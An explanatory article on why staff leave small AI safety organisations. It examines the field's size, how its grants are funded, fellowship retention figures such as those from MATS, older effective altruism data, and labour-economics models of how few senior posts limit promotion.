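# Staff retention in small AI safety organisations

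## AI safety organisations and the ways people leave them

AI safety is research, policy work and institution-building aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Much of it happens in very small organisations, such as a nonprofit with nine researchers, a policy group with five staff or a training programme run by three people. Staff retention is the share of an organisation's staff who still work there after a given time. It matters a great deal in small organisations because one departure can remove a tenth of the workforce or the only person who understands a project.

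One explanation for why people leave is that they care about the work and would like to continue, but a small organisation (one with fewer than about 25 staff) has no promotion to offer them, no room for a wider project, nobody with the time to supervise them well, and no certainty that it can pay them next year. This is plausible but hard to check, because it requires some knowledge of who the employers are, where their money comes from, and where people go when they resign.

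### The employers

Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI study how to make AI models behave as intended, or how to contain them when they don't. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Policy groups like the Centre for Governance of AI write proposals and advise governments. Field-building groups recruit, train, connect or fund people. For example, BlueDot Impact runs courses, and MATS pairs trainees with research mentors. Some universities host institutes, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and some governments have their own, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, also have safety teams. The best known of these companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

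A researcher at a six-person nonprofit who wants a different job has to leave, whereas a safety researcher at OpenAI, which has thousands of staff, can change jobs without changing employer. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the organisations consulted as having fewer than 50 staff and salaries that can't compete with those at big technology companies, and reports that they look for people with motives beyond pay.

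### How large the field is

"Roughly 1,100 to a few thousand" people work on existential risks from AI, according to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*. For scale, the Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000. The figure of 1,100 matches a list from September 2025, which had about 70 technical organisations with some 600 full-time equivalents and 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with about 500. Half of the organisations listed had five full-time equivalents or fewer, and about nine in ten had fewer than 25.

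That list covers organisations that openly work on AI safety, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. It misses people, such as some professors, who work on the problem without calling it AI safety, and it probably overcounts at broad institutes where only some staff do relevant work. It also predates most of the large grants of 2026, so the field is probably larger now. A separate directory, Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, has 117 organisations in 16 countries. The similar count is only weak confirmation because the directory's entry criteria are loose. One entry has a note that nobody has confirmed the organisation's safety mission from strong primary sources.

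The numbers are worse at the frontier companies. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, reports roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The tally doesn't define "safety role", and the company counts range from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. The September 2025 list had about 25 people at OpenAI. Half a year of growth can't plausibly explain an eightfold difference, so the two counts must cover different jobs.

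Some small organisations plan to grow quickly. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions at least one AI safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year.

### Where the salaries come from

Most of the nonprofits sell little or nothing and depend on grants. Funders either look for organisations to support or publish a call for applications. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, notes that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder, usually finds its grants through its own research. It also notes that Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance is a fairly typical call for applications. Applicants began with an expression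 of interest, and grants were typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years.

A member of the funder's staff then investigates the proposal and recommends a sum. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. A project too new to be a charity can receive its money through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that lends it legal status, payroll and accounts.

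Once the grant arrives, staff care about the runway, which is how long the organisation can pay them from money already secured. An imaginary group of ten people that costs $2 million a year would have 24 months of runway on the first day of a two-year, $4 million grant, and six months a year and a half later. If no renewal has come by then, the director can't honestly promise anyone a job for the following year, however good their work has been.

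*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* states that one-off or one-year grants are the norm in academia and philanthropy, and argues that an experienced professional with a mortgage cannot be expected to accept less than two years of runway. It adds that even start-ups usually raise enough for 18 to 24 months. The best-supported organisations now get longer grants. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. A five-person group with no track record probably cannot count on the same terms.

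Most of the money also comes from one funder. In Manifund's table, Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the roughly $566 million listed for 2025 (72%) and $1 billion of the roughly $1.85 billion expected for 2026 (54%). These shares are rough because some funders have no figure for 2025, and money that passes from one funder through another can be counted twice. For a narrower set of work (technical safety, security and field-building), Coefficient itself reports $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026.

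Funders listed together may have given very different amounts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal backers for the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a three-year grant of $28.675 million from Coefficient alone, dated September 2025. The other backers presumably supplied a small part of the total, unless it was well above $30 million.

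Concentrated funding affects retention because a handful of grantmakers end up deciding matters that would seem to be up to the employer: how long a contract can be, what a manager can earn, whether there is a budget for a second team. Sometimes this helps staff. Coefficient Giving, for example, encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for good people. But concentration also leaves an organisation with few places to turn after a refusal, and the alternatives can be so erratic that even an employer that receives more than it hoped for has been unable to plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, closed its main 2026 round to applicants in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. According to Manifund, the round gave out more than twice the upper end of the fund's own estimate, yet some applications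 that its evaluators had recommended never went forward, and within days the fund publicly withdrew one recommendation over the recipient's public statements.

Governments also provide funding. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced 60 awards under its Alignment Project, with £27 million in total support from the government and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. This is substantial funding for small groups, though little compared with Coefficient's budget.

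### How people get in

Researchers usually enter AI safety through a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term training or research placement that typically lasts several months. The fellow works on a project under a mentor and leaves with a piece of research and a few people who can vouch for it. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) shows that programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and that many of the coming winter's cohorts have closed by October. Most of the programmes on the map state that applicants need no doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning.

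Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the lower estimate of the whole field's size. So small employers have many juniors to choose from, but far fewer people who can manage them. One reason is that the fellowships suit entry-level people and serve mid-career professionals badly, as *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues. There are fewer fellowships for generalists, who work in operations, programme management or field-building. 80,000 Hours notes that employers often find senior generalists through trusted referrals and meetings at conferences.

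### Five exits

Staff can leave for another safety organisation, which may be a larger nonprofit, a government institute, or their old employer's funder. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* notes that foundations give their own staff the security, senior titles and pay that their grantees struggle to offer, and cites pay of $250,000 to $400,000 for senior programme officers at Open Philanthropy.

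People who leave can also go to a frontier AI company, where the pay is higher. 80,000 Hours estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their staff roughly five- to tenfold since 2023. Some leavers join a safety team and others join teams that make the models more capable, though the distinction can become less clear after they arrive. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the latest in a long line of such exits and disbanded teams.

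The third way people leave is to found a new organisation, which funders now invite them to do. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Manifund, its funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million. New organisations also recruit staff. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was hiring scientists, engineers and operations staff when it published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and some of those hires will come from smaller groups.

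The usual statistics miss people who leave the field altogether. Training programmes count how many alumni got a job in AI safety. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay that grew out of a summer in a residency for generalists, points out that someone who is gone six months later still counts as a success. It also describes a resident who arrived well connected and fairly sure of a major life change, burned out quickly, and went back towards a more conventional career.

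In the fifth case, people leave because the organisation closes. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for years one of the field's main academic centres, closed in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, but Manifund lists a Transformative AI Fund as its successor, so a closure need not disperse all the staff.

### One resignation, two ledgers

Suppose that an engineer named Hanna resigns after three years at an AI evaluation organisation with twelve staff. She wrote the software that runs its tests, and nobody else knows it well.

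When a researcher leaves a small evaluation organisation, her employer faces much the same months of recruiting and delayed tests wherever she goes, but the effect on the field depends heavily on her destination. If she leaves to lead a team of six at a larger nonprofit, the field keeps her and probably gets more out of her than before, though the delayed tests count against that gain. If she founds a second evaluator, the field may get a useful new organisation, or a near copy of the old one with two overworked directors instead of one. A move to a frontier company's safety team is harder to judge, because its effect depends on how much influence the team has and on what she would have done outside the company. If she joins the same company's advertising group, or returns to the bank where she used to work, the field loses her too. That loss is smaller if she had been miserable and getting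 little done for a year, or if a good replacement is already finishing a fellowship.

A second measure, field retention, is therefore needed. It is the share of people who still work on AI safety after a given time, whoever employs them. If four of the evaluator's twelve staff leave over three years, and three of those four still work on AI safety, staff retention is 8 out of 12, or 67%, while field retention is 11 out of 12, or 92%. Staff retention can look alarming even when most people have stayed in the field. It can also look good when there is a problem, since an employer that keeps everyone may be keeping some people in jobs that use half of what they can do.

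### The claim in four parts

The claim that small organisations lose committed people through their own limits is really four claims, and each could be true without the others.

Promotion here means moving into a senior post, one that leads a team, a research agenda or a function such as operations. A group of ten has perhaps two or three such posts, and the founders usually hold them. However, 80,000 Hours argues that the field is growing so fast that people who perform well can advance quickly, and reports that organisations struggle most to fill senior management and operations jobs. If those jobs are vacant, a lack of openings can't be the whole problem. The openings may be at other organisations, or employers may doubt that their own juniors are ready for them.

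People may leave over project scope when their research outgrows the budget or the organisation changes direction and moves away from their work. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* describes the sort of role that attracts experienced people, with a $2 million budget, at least five staff to hire and manage, and a prominent publication at the end. Few organisations of eight people can offer that to anyone except the director.

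Good supervision requires a manager with the time and skill to set clear goals and give useful feedback. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, which records one observer's impression of one summer, reports that several residents were surprised by vague expectations and poor follow-through from senior colleagues. It suggests that mid-career arrivals will notice these problems more because they have seen competent management elsewhere.

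Security covers runway and pay together, since a person with children will weigh a lower salary and an uncertain contract as one package.

Much of the argument for all four comes from people who recruit. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* explains why experienced candidates turn jobs down, but those reasons may not be why people who accepted later leave. Safety researchers also leave large employers. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 with warnings about risk, and neither company is short of senior posts or money. If smallness is the cause, people doing similar work for similar pay should leave small organisations at a higher rate than large ones, those who leave should tend to move to bigger jobs, and resignations should cluster in the months before a grant runs out.

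## How many people leave

An attrition rate is the number of departures in a year divided by that year's average headcount. If three people resign from the twelve-person evaluator in a year, and the director replaces each of them quickly, the rate is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If everyone who remains has the same one-in-four chance of leaving in each later year, about 32% of the starting group (0.75⁴), or roughly four of the original twelve, would still be there after four years.

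The field loses far fewer people than the evaluator does. If 25% leave the evaluator each year and four in five of them take other AI safety jobs, only 5% leave the field each year. After four years, about 81% of the original group would still work on AI safety, although about two-thirds would have left the evaluator.

The 32% depends heavily on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to leave. Suppose four of the twelve are in their first year and have a 50% chance of leaving, while the other eight have a 12.5% chance. The expected number of departures that year is still three. But newcomers who stay past their first year then have the same 12.5% chance as the others, so after four years about half of the starting group is still there. A high rate can also come from a single post. If one job turns over three times in a year, attrition is 25% even if the other eleven people stay.

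Three departures are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If twelve people decide independently whether to leave and three resign, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 5% to 57%. The real uncertainty is greater because one resignation can prompt another.

### Tenure so far and completed stays

Employers often know how long their current staff have been with them, but this is not the same as how long people stay. An old online exchange about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, shows the problem with confusing the two. A CFAR staff member wrote that Americans spend a median of 4.2 years in a job, while CFAR's employees had stayed a median of 2.2 years. Seven employees (32%) had left within their first year, and some CFAR staff had grown excited about projects outside its narrow focus.

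A reader objected that the 4.2 years measured how long Americans had been in their current jobs so far. If everyone stayed in a job for exactly 40 years, a survey on any given day would include people at every stage, and the median answer would be 20. The reader roughly estimated completed stays at eight years. If that is right, CFAR's turnover was further from the national norm than its staff member had thought.

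Doubling the number isn't a safe rule, however, because a survey on a random day is also more likely to catch long stays than short ones. In an office with two desks, one person might sit at the first for ten years while ten people in turn spend a year each at the second. Ten of the eleven completed stays lasted a year. But on a random day, the person at the first desk will have been there for five years on average and the person at the second for six months, so average tenure so far is 2.75 years, much longer than the typical stay of one year. In an organisation of stable size where everyone always has the same chance of leaving, the two errors cancel out, and average tenure so far equals the average completed stay.

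CFAR's figure of 2.2 years is too low if it includes people who still worked there, because their stays had not finished. It also covers only about 22 people. A better method is to follow everyone hired in a given year and record how many remain after one year, two years and so on. This method counts people who are still employed as having stayed at least as long as they have so far.

Growth makes tenure even harder to interpret in AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the count of 1,100 full-time equivalents, estimates that there were about 400 in 2022. Even if nobody had left in between, about 700 of the 1,100, or nearly two-thirds, would have arrived within roughly three years. Short tenures at a safety nonprofit may therefore mean only that it has been hiring. The growth also doesn't show how many people left, because a net gain of 700 could come from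 700 arrivals and no departures, or from 1,000 arrivals and 300 departures.

### What happened to the fellows

The most quoted retention figure in AI safety is that about 80% of alumni of MATS, the research mentoring programme, still work in the field. It measures whether people stay in the field rather than with an employer, and many of the alumni have never been on the staff of a small organisation. MATS has published several counts, which differ in whom they include and how they define staying.

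| Source | People covered | What counted as staying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, recruitment notice, 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | "Working on AI safety/security", with no definition | 80% |
| MATS, alumni survey, 2024 | 72 respondents from the first four programmes | A job or internship in alignment or control (49%), or independent alignment research (29%) | 78% |
| MATS, follow-up of the spring 2024 extension | 18 people, about five months later | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
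| MATS, alumni survey, 2025 | 106 respondents whose cohort is known | Affiliation with an AI safety organisation | 95%, added up from the figures for each cohort |

The 2024 survey is the most useful of these because MATS published the response rate and the categories. The 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, which implies a total of about 157, and about 56 of the respondents (78%) were working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, so the true share is more likely to be somewhat below 78% than above it.

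More than a third of those 56 people were independent researchers, who had no employer to leave. The categories were also loose. One alumnus who chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and another was helping to build start-ups meant to boost AI safety.

MATS's follow-up of the extension, a funded period in which fellows continue their research, is small, but its results are less encouraging. After five months, 61% were in full-time safety work, 22% were doing some work related to safety, and 17% had no job. A third of the group was doing independent research. Five months is early, and some fellows may have found jobs since.

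The 95% figure deserves little weight. MATS describes the 2025 survey as opt-in, heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and best read as an upper bound. Its written summary gives affiliation with AI safety organisations as "50–80%+" across cohorts, but its table shows 83% to 100%. For the newest cohort, the table lists all 18 respondents at a frontier lab and 94% at an AI safety organisation, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the coding contains an error.

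A later recruitment notice from MATS applied a figure close to the headline 80% to alumni in general, not only to those who graduated before 2025. Including recent graduates makes the figure easier to reach. About three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, so many of them are still working on safety because the programme is still paying them.

The 80% also doesn't cover a fixed period. The former fellows it described in 2025 had finished between about nine months and three and a half years earlier. If the average was two years, that would be a loss of about 11% a year. But the losses probably didn't come at a steady rate, because some fellows never found a first job in the field. The evaluator's twelve staff all have found one, so they may well stay in the field at a higher rate than former fellows do.

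In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS and the fellowship of the Centre for the Governance of AI. About 80% appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay extracted the data partly with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in the field, and calls the result directional. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, were at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety, and the choice of whether to count them as having left the field could alone change the result by several points.

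The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, since they include only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay found 218 people from MATS, which reports 446 fellows. People who have gone back to ordinary software jobs may not list the fellowship, which would make retention look too high, but some senior people may have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The profiles also include current participants, who appear to have stayed in the field because their fellowship has not ended. The agreement on 80% is weaker confirmation than it appears, because MATS supplies a third of the sample and both sources are more likely to find people who stayed.

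The dataset is more reliable on repeat fellowships. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. The share who went on to another was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, which seems to feed people into other programmes. Clay thought repeat fellowships were inefficient, while a commenter compared them to a student doing several internships. A person who spends a year in three placements can count as retained throughout, even though no organisation has kept them for more than a few months.

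Other programmes provide less evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 of them, found that two publish a response rate for the survey behind their results and none has a comparison group. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts, without a denominator. The Talos Fellowship's figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) appears only in an appeal for donations.

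Better evidence may exist but be unpublished. Replying to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed investigations of the programme's impact but had never shared them publicly. The audit proposes that programmes check who is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, both among the people they admitted and among those they narrowly rejected. Programmes could find most of this information in public profiles. The check is mainly meant to show whether fellowships make a difference, but it would also measure retention over a fixed period, which the current figures don't do.

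### Older figures from effective altruism

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, supplied many of AI safety's early staff and donors. Figures on how many people leave the movement are mostly five to ten years old and include people who worked on global poverty, animal welfare and other causes. They are useful mainly as history and because they follow people for longer than any of the fellowship data.

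The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, had a team of about 17 in 2011, including volunteers. An anonymous commenter estimated that four of them had dropped out after six and a half years. A recount in 2020 found that three (18%) had dropped out and two more were less involved than before. Time can't easily explain the lower number, so the two people counting must have defined dropping out differently or known different things about their old colleagues. The recount treated people as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped doing work it considered high-impact, so someone who left CEA for another charity in the movement counted as having stayed. A private check on the early staff of another organisation found that about 14% had dropped out over roughly six years.

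A somewhat larger group attended a weekend retreat that CEA held in 2014. Of the 69 people on the attendance list, about ten (14%) had dropped out six years later. None of the 14 listed as staff had clearly dropped out, and only one of the 24 speakers had. People counted as staying if they were doing something as demanding as keeping a pledge to give 10% of their income to charity, and those who checked the names started from what they personally knew. Most of the people who dropped out had been new or loosely involved in 2014. If AI safety is similar, committed staff who leave a small employer will mostly remain in the field, though a few dozen people from one retreat are too few to establish that.

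Most people can stay in a field even when turnover in a particular job is very fast. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our mistakes*, the organisation had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019, and its plans often changed when its leader did.

*Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (West, 2021) provides the closest thing to a retention rate for employees across several organisations. Of the people who took part in CEA's projects in 2020, 50–70% did so again in the first half of 2021, based on a simple match, mostly of email addresses. West then checked by hand the attendees of one online conference who had said they worked for an effective altruism organisation, and found that 95.3% showed at least one of several signs of still being involved. If 4.7% left each year, about 79% would remain after five years. But people who had changed jobs could still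 count as involved.

The choice of method matters even more in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, where three approaches to much the same question gave retention of about 16%, 60% and 74%.

The 16% comes from matching email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in the 2015 survey, 16% appeared with the same address in 2017 and 15% in 2018. (The survey's conclusion describes this as retention after four to five years, but the gap is only two or three.) Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27% appeared again in 2018. Nearly three-quarters of a movement is unlikely to have left in a year, and this method counts people as gone if they change addresses, leave the box blank or skip a survey.

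Rethink Priorities got the 60% figure by comparing whole samples. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, so at least that many were involved by then. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which is 59% of 1,500. Some of those 885 may never have taken the 2014 survey, and counting them would mask the departure of others who had. People who were still involved but didn't take the 2018 survey count as having left. In the comments on the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, a reader argued that the method should slightly underestimate retention. The person who replied agreed but maintained that the true rate was still hard to estimate.

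The 74% comes from Giving What We Can, the group that runs the 10% pledge. In 2014 it estimated that 5.8% of its members stopped donating each year. The 74% extrapolates that single year's rate over five years (0.942⁵), and Rethink Priorities thought it was probably too high. Keeping a pledge also differs from keeping a job, since it takes a lot of money but very little time.

### What employers publish

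Data on departures from named organisations would be much better evidence on staff retention, but employers' public updates tend to be about growth. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that the organisation had reached 50 staff and lists new hires for most of its teams, including six in operations over the year. It doesn't list departures, so it's unclear how many of the hires were replacements.

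Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that works on AI among other causes. Its annual report, *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, 2025), mentions several leadership transitions, a few extended absences and the upcoming spin-out of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as a separate organisation. Its account of the year's challenges does not include the number of departures.

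The spin-out shows why even a published figure would need careful interpretation. When a team becomes its own organisation, everyone in it leaves the parent's payroll, though they may keep working together in the same office. A simple attrition rate would count them all as departures, as it would when a project leaves its fiscal sponsor. It would also count an official at a government institute who returns to their home department as planned at the end of a secondment. An accurate count would separate resignations, dismissals, the ends of fixed-term contracts and transfers of whole teams.

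There appears to be no public data tracking departures across the field over time. Surveys of intentions, such as the one in which 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, can't replace it because many people who think about leaving don't go. Outsiders currently can't tell whether small organisations lose people faster than large ones, and employers can see only their own figures.

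Collecting the data would be manageable. If annual attrition were 25% at small organisations and 15% at large ones, a study would need to follow roughly 250 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A twelve-person evaluator would take two decades to accumulate that many staff-years, but about twenty evaluators of that size could do it in one year if each reported its headcount, its departures and where the leavers went.

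## Promotion when there are few senior posts

Suppose that two of the evaluator's twelve staff hold senior posts, one leading research and the other operations. The other ten are juniors, which here means anyone below a senior post. A junior can move up only when one of the two seniors leaves or the organisation creates another senior post. If M is the number of senior posts, q the share that fall vacant in a year and g the yearly growth in their number, there are M(q + g) openings a year. If the organisation promotes one of its J juniors into every opening, the average junior's chance of promotion that year is:

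M(q + g) / J

If an organisation has ten juniors and two senior posts, adds no senior posts, and each senior has a 10% chance of leaving, a junior's average chance of promotion is 2 × 0.1 ÷ 10, or 2%. If the number of senior posts also grows by 50%, from two to three, the chance is 12%. Hiring outsiders for half of the openings halves the chance in either case.

| Organisation | Growth in senior posts | Openings a year | Junior's chance if insiders get every opening | Junior's chance if insiders get half |
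|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 senior posts, 10 juniors | None | 0.2 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 senior posts, 10 juniors | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 6% |
| 20 senior posts, 100 juniors | None | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 20 senior posts, 100 juniors | 50% | 12 | 12% | 6% |

Over four years, a yearly chance of 2% comes to about 8%. A yearly chance of 12% comes to about 40%, if both levels keep growing at the same pace.

A bigger staff doesn't guarantee more senior posts. If a new grant pays for five more researchers who all report to the same two people, each junior's chance of promotion falls from 2% to 1.3%. Growth that does add senior posts improves juniors' chances only while it continues. After four years of growing 50% a year, the evaluator would have about 60 staff, with ten in senior posts and 50 juniors. If it then stopped growing, the juniors' chance would drop back to 2%, and might go lower for a while because most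 of the people above them would be new in their posts and unlikely to leave soon.

Founders may also stay longer than a 10% vacancy rate implies. If each of the two founders has only a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, a junior at an organisation that isn't growing has a 1% chance of promotion that year.

### The same odds at ten times the size

An organisation with 20 senior posts and 100 juniors has the same ratio of juniors to senior posts as the evaluator, so its juniors also have a 2% chance of promotion each year. But it averages two openings a year, while the evaluator averages one every five years. If seniors leave independently of one another, there is a 35% chance that no senior post opens at the evaluator in the next five years. At the larger organisation, the chance that none opens in a given year is 12%.

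The difference matters to someone deciding whether to wait for a senior post. If each opening goes to the strongest remaining junior, the strongest junior at the evaluator and the tenth-strongest at the larger organisation can both expect to wait about five years. But the junior at the evaluator has a 10% chance of waiting more than eleven years, while the one at the larger organisation has about a 4% chance of waiting more than eight.

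The larger organisation also offers more sideways moves. A researcher there who doesn't get on with her team lead, or who wants to try policy work, can probably change teams. The evaluator has one research lead, and its only other senior post is in operations, a job a researcher may have neither the skills nor the wish to do. A sideways move isn't a promotion, but it can let a researcher leave a bad match or build career capital (the skills, reputation and contacts that improve later job options) without resigning.

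Growth raises the chance of promotion, while a larger size makes the wait more predictable and gives staff other things to do in the meantime. A group of twelve that is expanding quickly can promote people faster than a static organisation of 120.

### What happens when seniors stay

The best evidence on blocked promotions comes from Italian companies. In December 2011, the government raised the requirements for a state pension with less than a month's notice, and many people about to retire had to keep working. Small differences in age and years of contributions led to large differences in how much longer they had to work. In *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2021) could therefore compare similar firms where workers near retirement stayed for different lengths of time. They used records from about 104,000 firms with 10 to 200 workers in 2009,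 and an average of 26.

When higher-level workers stayed, fewer of their colleagues moved up. An extra 0.7 years of delay among white-collar workers reduced promotions from blue-collar to white-collar jobs by 14%, and an extra 0.3 years among managers reduced promotions into management by 16%. Delays among workers at the same level or below had no such effect, even though those workers also cost the firm money by staying on. This is good evidence that a shortage of posts, not just a higher wage bill, limited promotions.

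The effect also depended on how fast the firm was growing. For each extra year of delay, colleagues' annual wage growth fell by about 8% in the slowest-growing third of firms, all of which had been shrinking. In the fastest-growing third, all of which had been expanding, wage growth hardly changed.

The simple formula can't explain that last result, since an extra vacancy adds the same amount to a junior's chance whether the firm is growing or not. Bianchi and colleagues use a fuller version:

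(g + q) / ((1 − d) × λ × s)

Here s is the number of juniors per senior post, d is the share of juniors who leave in a year, and λ is the share of juniors who could do the senior job. The result is the chance of promotion for a qualified junior who stays, and it can't exceed 100%. If a fifth of the evaluator's juniors leave each year and half could do a senior job, a qualified junior who stays has a 5% chance of promotion with no growth and a 30% chance with 50% growth.

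When a firm grows fast enough to have a senior opening for every qualified junior, the number of promotions depends on how many juniors are qualified. An AI safety organisation in this position would not promote more people by creating more posts. It would need to prepare its juniors better, which takes supervisors it may not have.

*Crowded Career Ladders* (Badalyan, 2025) found a similar pattern after a German reform raised women's early retirement age by at least three years. Firms promoted fewer younger colleagues and hired fewer people from outside, and middle-aged workers close to the older women on the career ladder lost the most. But colleagues in different kinds of jobs sometimes gained when the women who stayed had knowledge specific to the firm. A founder who stays for ten years may likewise block one person's promotion but help several other people work better.

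The Italian study also found that blocked workers were no more likely to resign. Where retirements came later, voluntary departures among colleagues were between 0% and 0.9% lower, depending on the sample, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Instead, employers laid off about 10% more people and hired about 2% fewer. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that people stayed because they would have lost their progress towards promotion by leaving, and might have had to start lower down elsewhere. Workers over 55, whose wages suffered most, had the most seniority to lose.

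This is perhaps only weak evidence against the claim that people leave small organisations for lack of promotion. The average colleague lost at most about €718 over four years, which is little reason to resign, and Italy was in recession. Unlike clerks at an Italian manufacturer, AI safety staff may also be able to get promoted by resigning, because other employers in the field are advertising senior jobs.

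This evidence does not cover the smallest AI safety groups. The researchers excluded firms with fewer than ten workers because their structures were too simple for a study of blocked careers. For example, a group of four people who all report to the founder has no intermediate posts to promote anyone into. About half of AI safety organisations have five full-time equivalents or fewer.

### Whether smallness itself is a disadvantage

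Large employers may offer worse odds of promotion than small ones. Ke, Li and Powell (2015), in *Managing Careers in Organizations*, modelled a firm that motivates junior staff with the prospect of better-paid senior jobs. As in the calculation above, the rate of promotion in the model depends on the ratio of junior to senior posts, not on the total number of staff. However, they cite evidence that larger firms tend to have more juniors for each senior. They also cite Belzil and Bognanno's study of more than 30,000 American executives, in which people at larger employers moved up more slowly.

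Juniors can have a better chance of promotion in a small group than in a large department. At the same vacancy rate, a junior has a 5% chance in a group with two senior posts and four juniors, compared with 1% in a department with ten senior posts and 100 juniors.

Small groups may lose that advantage by hiring from outside. In the basic version of the model, the firm never hires outsiders for senior jobs, because the prospect of promotion also keeps juniors working hard, and appointing an outsider wastes that incentive. An outsider gets the job only if she is enough better than the insiders to make up for this loss. That will often be the case at an organisation with four juniors, because there are so few people to compare her with. Ke and colleagues report that larger firms favour insiders more for senior jobs. Even so, outsiders filled a quarter of the higher-level vacancies at one large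 American firm that Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom studied.

The model also includes two ways for an employer to create openings without growing. It can push seniors out, as some companies did through mandatory retirement, or it can have more senior posts than the work requires. Neither suits a small nonprofit well. The seniors are often founders whom the funders know and trust, and someone promoted to "team lead" without a team to manage gains little except the title.

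Bennett and Levinthal (2017) focus on growth in *Firm Lifecycles*. They model employees who can choose to put in extra effort, at a personal cost of c, to improve how the firm works. If everyone does so, an improvement happens with probability z, and one of the n employees then gets a promotion worth w. Each person's effort contributes z/n to that probability, and each has a 1/n chance of being promoted if the improvement happens. The effort is therefore worthwhile for an employee only if wz/n² is at least c, so the promotion must be worth at least cn²/z. If the number of employees doubles, the promotion must be worth four times as much.

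From this they derive three stages in a firm's life. A young, fast-growing firm can motivate people with modest pay rises because promotions are frequent. As growth slows, promotions become rarer, and each has to come with a larger rise. Eventually the rise needed becomes too expensive, and people stop doing more than their jobs require.

The theory is plausible, but the paper contains no data on real firms, and its result about numbers depends on the strong assumption that there is only one promotion to win, however many employees there are. If a firm ten times the size had ten promotions to give, each employee would have the same chance of getting one. The two models differ on this point, and the evidence that larger firms have more juniors per senior suggests that the number of promotions grows with firm size, but less than proportionally.

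A nonprofit whose growth slows is in a worse position than the firm in the model. Its growth depends more on grants than on sales, and it may be unable to offer large pay rises in place of frequent promotions. In a model by Li, Powell and Ke (2018), a firm may expand because it needs promotion opportunities for its existing employees. An AI safety group could try to keep growing for the same reason, by asking for a larger grant whether or not the extra work is worth doing. Bort, Wiklund and Yu (2025), who studied start-ups, note that growth creates opportunities for employees but is likely to harm them when it is too fast.

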